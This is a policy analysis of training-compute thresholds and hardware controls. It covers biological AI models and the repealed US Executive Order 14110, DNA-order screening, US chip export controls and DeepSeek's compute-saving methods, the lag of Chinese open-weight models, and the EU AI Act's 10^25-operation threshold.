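A protein language model learns from protein sequences alone, by filling in amino acids that its developers have hidden. Evolution tends to keep proteins that work, so patterns in the sequences carry information about structure and function. Researchers often adapt such a model to a specific task instead of training one from scratch. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 recent models and found that 253 were adaptations of an existing model, including 58 of the protein language model ESM2.

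A genome model treats DNA as text written in a four-letter alphabet and learns to predict the next letter. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and generate new stretches of DNA.

These tools are useful in medicine. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organization, used its structure predictor ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, between 36% and 88% of its compact designs worked. Governments worry that similar abilities could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

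### Training compute

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, give no total for AlphaFold 2's training compute, but they describe the hardware. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each core can perform about 61 trillion operations a second. If the cores achieved 30% of that, the rate assumed earlier for the H100, the total was

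128 × (61 × 10^12) × 0.3 × 950,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The finished system combined five models, and DeepMind trained a sixth to produce extra training data. Even six such runs at full speed would total less than half of 10^23 operations.

Most of the figures for larger models in the following table come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues. The ESMC figure comes from EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*. Basecamp Research's *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes EDEN, a family of genome models. EDEN's total is an estimate based on its 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens.

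| Model | Year | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Structure predictor | about 2 × 10^21 per run | 0.02 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | Protein language model | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | Protein language model | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| ESMC 6B | 2024 | Protein language model | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.4 |
| Evo 2 40B | 2025 | Genome model | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23 |
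| EDEN 28B | 2026 | Genome model | about 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | General language model | about 9.4 × 10^26 | 9,400 |

Evo 2 took about two-thirds as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, a general model from late 2024. GPT-6 Astra, a newer frontier model, took roughly 400 times as much as Evo 2.

Growth in the training compute of biology models has also slowed. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that this compute had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years. A later Epoch AI analysis, which covered more models and tested for a change in the trend, found that growth among the largest protein language models fell to about 3.7-fold a year after mid-2021 (interval 2.0 to 6.0). Among the largest specialized models, such as structure predictors, it fell to 2.2-fold a year after mid-2022 (interval 1.1 to 7.4).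 The biggest runs in the table fit the slower trend or fall below it, since Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B had two years earlier.

### Where AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from

AlphaFold 2 became well known through CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that nobody has published yet. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. At least four things contributed to this result.

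AlphaFold 2 keeps a record of how the amino acids in each pair relate to each other. It repeatedly checks the pairs in groups of three, because the distances between three points have to be consistent with one another. It also feeds its output back in several times to refine the structure. Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that many had improved accuracy.

**Evolutionary sequences.** For each protein, AlphaFold 2 looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. One of the databases it searches contains about 2.2 billion sequences. Accuracy drops substantially when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Two of its databases draw heavily on genetic material collected from places such as soil and seawater. Removing either one lowered accuracy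 by less than a point on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points.

Laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and put them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind added to this data by using an early version of the model to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences. It then trained the final version on both, with 75% of the examples coming from the predictions.

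At the H100 prices used earlier, 2.2 × 10^21 operations cost about $12,000. Many university groups could have paid for a final training run of that size, so its cost can't explain why DeepMind succeeded first. The company's experiments probably used much more compute, but the total is unknown.

These results don't give a percentage for each factor, because the removal tests measure one component at a time and, as with language models, the separate effects need not add up. But the size of AlphaFold 2's final run suggests that hardware contributed much less to this advance than the 87% in Thompson and colleagues' regression.

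AlphaFold 2 is therefore good evidence for premise 2 if "better algorithms" includes better use of data. But the model was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades collecting, and neither faster chips nor better programming could have replaced that data quickly.

### Later systems with simpler designs or less training

Outside researchers soon reproduced the result. *OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2 trained on 44 Nvidia A100 chips, scored 73.8 on the next CASP contest, against 74.6 for the original. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time, or about 1,500 chip-hours, so accepting slightly worse predictions avoids most of the compute. OpenFold still relied on AlphaFold 2, because the predicted structures in its training data were generated with AlphaFold 2's weights.

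Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the specialized architecture was necessary in *SimpleFold*. Their model uses ordinary transformer blocks, without looking up related proteins or checking groups of three amino acids. The largest version performs competitively with leading predictors on standard tests. A version with 100 million parameters keeps about 90% of that performance and can run on a laptop.

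SimpleFold is less of a win for small systems than it looks, because it replaced the specialized design with scale. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predicted by earlier models, and describe the training as larger in scale than that of previous folding models. SimpleFold also relies on a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM2 to process each sequence. AlphaFold 2's design allowed it to learn from scarce data. Once it and similar programs had filled public databases with predictions, a simpler network could learn from those.

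ESMFold2 relies on compute even more. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold 2, across a range of tests. ESMFold2 is built on ESMC 6B, which took roughly 100 times as many operations to train as one AlphaFold 2 run. It can work from a single sequence, which makes predictions about ten times faster. The larger training run presumably stored in ESMC's parameters some of the information that AlphaFold 2 looks up for each protein.

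Comparisons of model size can exaggerate how much training compute better methods save. EvolutionaryScale reports that ESMC with 300 million parameters performs about as well as ESM2 with 650 million. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that training a 150-million-parameter version of ESM2 took about 10^21 operations, based on roughly a trillion tokens. If the 650-million-parameter version was trained on the same amount of data, it took 4 × 10^21. The smaller ESMC model needs less compute to run, but training it took 1.26 × 10^22 operations, about three times as many. EvolutionaryScale deliberately trained its smaller models for longer than was efficient, so better methods may still have saved some compute at equal performance, though the published numbers don't show how much.

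### Whether larger models keep improving

How much compute helps protein models seems to depend on the task. EvolutionaryScale tested how well its models' internal representations predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Performance rose steadily with training compute and showed no sign of leveling off up to 6 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the largest ESM2 model on most benchmarks.

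*AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, concludes that larger protein language models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than their predecessors. It suggests that new kinds of data, and designs suited to them, may matter more than scale alone. Brixi and colleagues found that the larger version of Evo 2, a DNA model, was more sensitive than the smaller one to deletions in some genes that regulate other genes.

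Data quality also affects how much a developer gains from scale. Basecamp Research trained genome models on its own collection of DNA and on the open collection behind Evo 2. The loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.058 for its own data and 0.047 for the open data. If those exponents hold, making a model 10 times as large lowers the loss by about 12% with Basecamp's data and 10% with the open data. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its data are better, but the pattern agrees with the experiments on text.

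Biology models may also run short of data before they run short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the main public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, and ESMC has since been trained on 2.8 billion. Database growth ranged from 6.5% a year for laboratory structures to 31% for DNA, far slower than the growth in training compute. Epoch AI later concluded in a survey that data availability and quality limit progress in biology more than compute does, and that compute may be even less relevant to misuse.

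The evidence for premise 2 is therefore mixed here. AlphaFold 2's design and data mattered more than its hardware. Since then, more compute has clearly improved structure prediction but has helped less reliably with other tasks.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 told companies to report to the federal government on what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning powerful models that people might misuse. The Commerce Department was to write a technical definition. Until it did, the order covered two groups:

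- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations on "primarily biological sequence data".

Developers had to describe their plans, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

The order does not explain the lower figure. It was probably chosen because the general threshold would have missed biology. xTrimoPGLM-100B, then the largest known model of its kind, fell short of 10^26 by a factor of about 170. Biological risk was also one of the order's main concerns, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks (letter published by Senator Reed's office, 2024).

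In early 2024, Epoch AI found only one model above the lower threshold of 10^23 operations and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it. The one model came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, so the American reporting duty may never have applied to it. ESM3 and ESMC 6B, both from the American company EvolutionaryScale, passed the threshold later that year. At least three models had exceeded it by the time President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, nearly 15 months after it was issued and before the release of Evo 2.

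The word "primarily" also left a gap. Galactica, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and DNA databases, but most of its training data were text, so the biology rule probably didn't cover it. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could include every known protein sequence and still avoid both thresholds. Such a model is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and 7 billion proteins of 300 amino acids each would make up about 2 trillion of those, or a fifth.

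Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed three days after the repeal, set no compute threshold for biology or anything else. The 2025 federal measures most directly relevant to biological misuse concern orders for synthetic DNA. California law still has a threshold of 10^26 operations, but every biology model in the table was trained with less than a fortieth of that.

### Whether a biology threshold is worth having

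Critics of compute thresholds can point to models on both sides of the US threshold for biology. AlphaFold 2 was far below it, and most models in Epoch AI's survey have tens of millions to a few billion parameters. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that rules designed for chatbots may do little about biological tools, some of which could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible.

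Some models above the threshold seem less worrying than their size suggests. Evo 2 exceeded it more than 20-fold, but Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as humans, other animals and plants. When they tested the finished model on proteins from human viruses, its predictions did not correlate with laboratory measurements. A much smaller model trained on the excluded data could do better at that task while staying far below the threshold, so an operation count can't show which model is more worrying.

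The cutoff is also arbitrary for individual models. Evo 2's smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which comes to almost exactly 10^23 operations. How its developers round these numbers could therefore determine whether it counts as regulated.

Supporters of a separate threshold can reply that complying with it costs developers very little. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $500,000, so a developer who crosses the threshold can probably afford to write a report. The threshold affects only a few organizations, but their models matter more than their small number suggests because other researchers build on them.

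A reporting rule could also fill a gap left by voluntary practice. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment. Among models other than frontier language models, only 1.4% had any documented safeguard. The rule would at least let the government know who was training the largest models and whether they had checked for dangerous abilities.

But the developers whom the threshold would catch often take precautions already. The teams behind Evo 2 and ESMC assessed the risks before release, and EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data for the open version of ESM3. For them, a reporting rule would do little more than inform the government. It would matter more for a less cautious future developer with a similar budget.

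A rule on training compute also does little to control the adaptation of existing models. As with open-weight language models, someone can train a large biology model further on a small, specialized dataset, and the regulator may never learn that the new model exists.

On balance, a biology-specific compute threshold is a reasonable way to get notice of the largest base models. But it doesn't reliably identify the most dangerous ones, because capability in this field also depends heavily on data and on the task.

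### Controls on data and DNA orders

If data limit biological AI more than compute does, a government could control the data instead. It could leave most biological databases open and restrict access to the part that would most help a model learn about dangerous pathogens. That part may be small, since viruses account for about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, and only some of them are known pathogens. Evo 2's results suggest that leaving the relevant sequences out of training weakens a model in that area.

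The protection is weaker when the model is open. Brixi and colleagues caution that further training on a specific task may get around the exclusion, and Epoch AI makes the same point about open models in general. Filtering training data therefore does little if others can easily obtain the excluded data. Restricting access to that data would address this, but much pathogen data is already public, and researchers need it for vaccines and disease surveillance.

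Developers can also put safeguards on a hosted service. Biohub's platform blocks requests that involve controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers with a legitimate need can apply for wider access. But Biohub has released the weights of ESMC 6B and ESMFold2 under a license that lets anyone run them elsewhere, where those blocks do not apply.

Screening of DNA orders happens at a later stage. A biological design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and many laboratories buy their DNA from commercial suppliers, who can compare each order with a list of sequences of concern and check who the customer is. This works the same way whether the design came from a model trained with 10^20 operations, a model trained with 10^24 or no model at all, so better algorithms can't make screening obsolete as they can a compute threshold.

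The US government adopted a screening framework in 2024, under Executive Order 14110, for researchers who receive federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for requiring federally funded institutions to use only suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises. Such a rule covers only buyers who receive federal funds, so a private buyer could still use a supplier that doesn't screen.

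AI may also make screening harder. Comparing orders with known sequences works best when a dangerous order resembles one of them, and Biohub reports that its designed proteins had little similarity to anything in public databases. Suppliers will probably need tools that predict what a sequence does, and the models used to create new designs could help build them.

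## Chip export controls and Chinese language models

Chip export controls are an exception to premise 3, that hardware policy affects only very large training runs, because a chip shortage can affect AI systems of any size. But better software might make up for the shortage. China offers the best evidence on this, because the United States has restricted its chip supply since October 2022, and Chinese developers have since released capable models that took unusually little compute to train.

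### US controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and has changed them often.

- **October 2022:** BIS began to require licenses for selling Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which the rule allowed.
- **October 2023:** BIS extended the controls to the H800. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.
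- **December 2024:** BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more of the equipment for making advanced chips.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for advanced chips worldwide. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
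- **January 2026:** BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of the H200, a successor to the H100, and began to review them case by case. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- **May 2026:** BIS confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a license wherever they are located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a gap.
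- **November 2026:** BIS restricted remote access to chips and added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The latest rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing in other countries, according to a BIS press release (2026). It took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centers that already provide more have until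 February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access.

American export controls are no longer the only cause of China's chip shortage. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

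Those quantities make a large difference for frontier models. At 30% of their top speed, 10,000 H200s would need about ten years to perform the 9.4 × 10^26 operations estimated for GPT-6 Astra. All 600,000 chips would need two months if one company could use them together.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, a month later. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse even though its training took 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on the better H100.

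V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters on every token and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 11.5 times DeepSeek-V3's total, almost the same as the ratio of chip-hours. Both developers got roughly 330 to 340 trillion useful operations a second from each chip. DeepSeek used less chip time mainly because V3 needed fewer operations, although DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the H800's slow connections between chips to maintain that speed.

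DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. At the $5.60 used earlier for an H100, the same run would cost $15.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or the failed runs and small experiments before the final run. If the final run made up a similar share of compute spending at DeepSeek as at the three developers Epoch AI studied, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million on compute in total, at $2 per chip-hour.

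R1 needed little more compute. If reinforcement learning added a fifth, as for its experimental predecessor R1-Zero, the total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 came out four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

Export controls cannot easily prevent a training run of V3's size. A Chinese company could still rent 760 H200s in one foreign data center without reaching the new limit, and those chips would finish the run in about five and a half months.

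But the comparison with Llama probably exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. Meta had chosen a dense design, which was already known to use a lot of compute for such a large model, and the leading American companies did not publish how much compute their models used. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's figures. Sanderson and colleagues calculate a compute-equivalent gain of about 11 from the chip-hours but warn that differences in chips and other methods affect this estimate.

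### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the model can store a lot of knowledge in its 671 billion parameters while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model. An earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model, with 16 billion parameters, matched the performance of the dense LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the compute.

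This design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so a company needs at least nine H800s, with 80 gigabytes each, to hold one copy. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one chip. The experts also have to exchange data constantly, so the design benefits from fast connections, which the H800 lacked.

DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the space and move between chips faster, and an H800 can process about twice as many of them a second. They are also less precise, so engineers have to find out which steps can tolerate the rounding errors. Low precision lets developers do more training with the same chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't affect whether a model crosses a training threshold based on operations.

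Another method saves memory when the model is in use. To write each new token, a language model uses stored information about all the earlier ones, and for long texts this information can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses it. Sanderson and colleagues describe an older method with the same aim, multi-query attention, which left training time almost unchanged but cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Such savings are valuable to a company that has enough chips to train a model but too few to serve all its users.

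### Savings that need a large cluster

Whether software can replace missing chips depends partly on how well new methods work at small scale. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose gains depend on scale. They consider the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs compute-dependent and estimate from published results that these gave gains by factors of 20 to 50 and 7 to 11, respectively. The compute-independent advances they studied each gave a gain of less than a factor of 2.

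They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. A gain below 1 means that the model with the method needed more compute than the plain model to reach the same loss.

| Method | Type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
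| FlashAttention (moves data less) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (skips some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The methods in the last two rows harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one. That fits the theory, but the experiment never reached a scale at which they helped. The results are also inconsistent, because with both methods the larger model's reported loss was lower than the plain model's, which should have produced a gain of at least 1.

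The table also casts doubt on the idea of compute-independent progress. The combined gain from the three methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. This may not be a trend, since only two sizes were tested and training stopped long before the models had finished learning. Even so, the results don't show that savings found in a small model will carry over to a large one.

A method can save chip time without changing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 by making better use of the fast memory on each chip.

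Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts designs, which gave DeepSeek its biggest saving. They expect most of the benefit above about 10^23 operations, because small models gain less from specialized experts. If so, DeepSeek could benefit from the design only because it had thousands of good chips. V3 is then evidence that software can make a moderate number of chips do much more, but weak evidence about what a developer could do with very few.

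Sanderson and colleagues also point out that companies with the most compute can test more ideas even when each test needs little compute, so a chip shortage may slow the search for methods that work at any scale.

### Who gains from better methods

A new method can help both a company short of chips and a rival with plenty of them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* models this with a curve that relates spending on training to performance. Better chips or algorithms move the curve, so a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

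Suppose three developers can use 100, 10 and 1 units of training compute, and methods become three times as efficient each year. Ability X requires 200 units of effective compute, measured by the methods of year 0.

| Year | Effective compute, largest developer | Middle developer | Smallest developer | Actual compute needed for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 67 |
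| 3 | 2,700 | 270 | 27 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 2,430 | 243 | 0.8 |

The largest developer reaches X in year 1, the middle one in year 3 and the smallest in year 5. The last column shows the access effect, and the growth in each developer's own column is the performance effect. Because of this growth, the largest developer is far beyond X by the time the middle one reaches it, and better methods never reduce the largest developer's tenfold advantage.

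In this example, a tenfold shortage of compute causes a lag of about two years. If all three budgets also grow fourfold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the lag shrinks to 11 months. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.3-fold shortage of effective compute, so a short lag can reflect a large difference in resources when the whole field is moving quickly.

The model assumes that all developers have the same methods and train their own models, but neither is true of DeepSeek and its rivals. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on more chips. The leading American companies keep most of their own methods secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their models' weights, so other developers can use those models without training their own.

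The cost of running models has fallen even faster than the cost of training them in this example. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The pace varies a great deal between tests. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

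A 13-fold annual fall in the cost of serving a model of a given quality would help companies that lack the chips to serve their users. A company with a quarter of its rival's budget could offer the same quality to the same number of people about six and a half months after the rival. But the estimate is in dollars, so it includes gains from newer chips, which a Chinese company may be unable to buy.

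### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, a month after its weights became public. On its capability index, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

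Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of the software tasks they can complete. By its estimate, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, though a small change in either rate would alter that date considerably.

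The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private results probably better reflect how the models compare on unfamiliar work.

Studies also disagree about the trend. By one index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek-V3 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The study with private benchmarks found the smallest gap around the release of R1, a month after V3. Both could be right, since R1's reasoning training greatly improved the same base model, but the studies also use different tests. SemiAnalysis gave V3 a score of 94.1 and GPT-4o, seven months older, 95.5.

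Distillation probably helps explain how quickly Chinese developers follow American ones. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek openly used the same technique to distill its own R1 into six smaller models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from American models. If the share is large, Chinese developers depend indirectly on the hardware their rivals used to train those models.

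### Whether the controls worked

People who think the controls failed can point to DeepSeek's V3, which came close to the frontier even though it was trained on weaker chips and used a tenth of the chip-hours that Llama did. Two years later, Chinese models are still only months behind the frontier. Sanderson and colleagues also cite V3 as evidence that such controls can't stop progress completely.

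The controls may also have had little effect for reasons other than software. DeepSeek's H800s complied with the rules when Nvidia introduced them, so V3 partly reflects a badly drawn first rule. Many restricted chips have also reached China, enough that the controls could have failed even without better algorithms. SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for the H100, that would be about 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many of them are newer models that draw more power.

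Supporters of the controls answer that the controls were meant to slow China down, and that China is still behind. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese companies face growing demand for computing, and they rented so much of it abroad that the November rule had an immediate effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since then.

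A lead of a few months may also be more valuable than it sounds. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models sharply cut the cost of tasks that closed models could already do. This pattern resembles the performance and access effects, and it leaves the early profits with the companies that have the most chips.

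The weakness of this second reading is that a lag can have causes other than the controls. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on SemiAnalysis's scale against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta faced no export controls either. Companies release open-weight models for many reasons and may keep their best ones private, so the open-weight lag is a poor measure of how far a chip shortage sets China back. Beijing also limits chip imports, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the current shortage is due to US controls.

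The controls seem to have limited how many people Chinese companies can serve and how large their training runs can be, but not to have stopped them from building models close to the frontier. Better software reduced the effect of these limits. It is unclear how much of the remaining lag would disappear if the controls were lifted.

### Evidence that would settle more of it

The November 2026 rule is close to an experiment. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented computing by February 2027 and their models then fall further behind over the next year, hardware was the binding constraint. If the lag stays the same while their compute falls, software is making up the difference, provided that smuggling and Chinese-made chips haven't filled the gap. The test needs private benchmarks and should include closed Chinese models. Results may take a year or more, since models released in early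 2027 will have used chips that the companies had before the rule.

Researchers would learn more from the total compute Chinese developers use than from the cost of one final training run. The total should include experiments, data generation and serving users, and it should distinguish chips in China from chips rented abroad. If a Chinese developer matched an American one with a tenth of the total compute, that would be strong evidence that software matters more than hardware. If their totals were similar, the more likely explanation for the match would be that the controls had failed to limit the Chinese developer's access to compute.

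The effect of distillation should be tested separately. American companies could make their models' outputs harder to collect, for example by hiding the models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. If Chinese progress then slowed with no change in chip supply, some of the progress now credited to algorithms had come from access to stronger models.

The prices and usage limits of Chinese AI services would help show whether companies lack chips for serving users. A company with too few chips has to ration long answers, raise prices or turn customers away, even if its best model scores well on benchmarks.

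## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

Export controls restrict who can buy chips. The European Union's AI Act does not limit how many chips developers use, but it attaches legal duties to the models they train, with the heaviest duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Such a threshold is the clearest example of premise 3, that hardware policy reaches only very large training runs. Better algorithms should also weaken this kind of policy more directly than any other, because they let developers build more capable models without crossing the threshold.

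### Two lines for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies the Act. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under a lower threshold, the Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only an indication, and a model below it still counts as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers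 are exempt from the first two duties.

This lower test excludes most of the narrow systems in the earlier sections. The Commission gives the example of a chess model trained with 10^24 operations, which is excluded because it can't generate language or pictures from text. The genome model Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10^24 operations and writes DNA, so the same reasoning seems to exclude it. Narrow systems escape here because of the legal definition rather than their small size, which is the reason given in Premise 3. A chess model trained with a thousand times more compute would still be excluded. The Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, which do not depend on compute. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, those rules apply only from December 2027 and August 2028.

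The Act itself sets the upper threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk, so its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties.

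### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that a model will cross it. Since companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total, because later training by the same company counts toward the same model. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples starts at 6.3 × 10^24 operations and would cross the threshold once post-training added about 60%. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could be slightly above 10^25.

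The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with test results. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission treats them as managing the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it.

The standard for a rebuttal changes over time because the Commission does not tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level of ability. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The largest known training run, for GPT-6 Astra, used about 94 times the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations has a much better case now than it would have had in 2024.

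The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations if it decides that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. DeepSeek-V3 shows why the Commission needs this power. It performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek used compute more efficiently, so the presumption covers only Llama.

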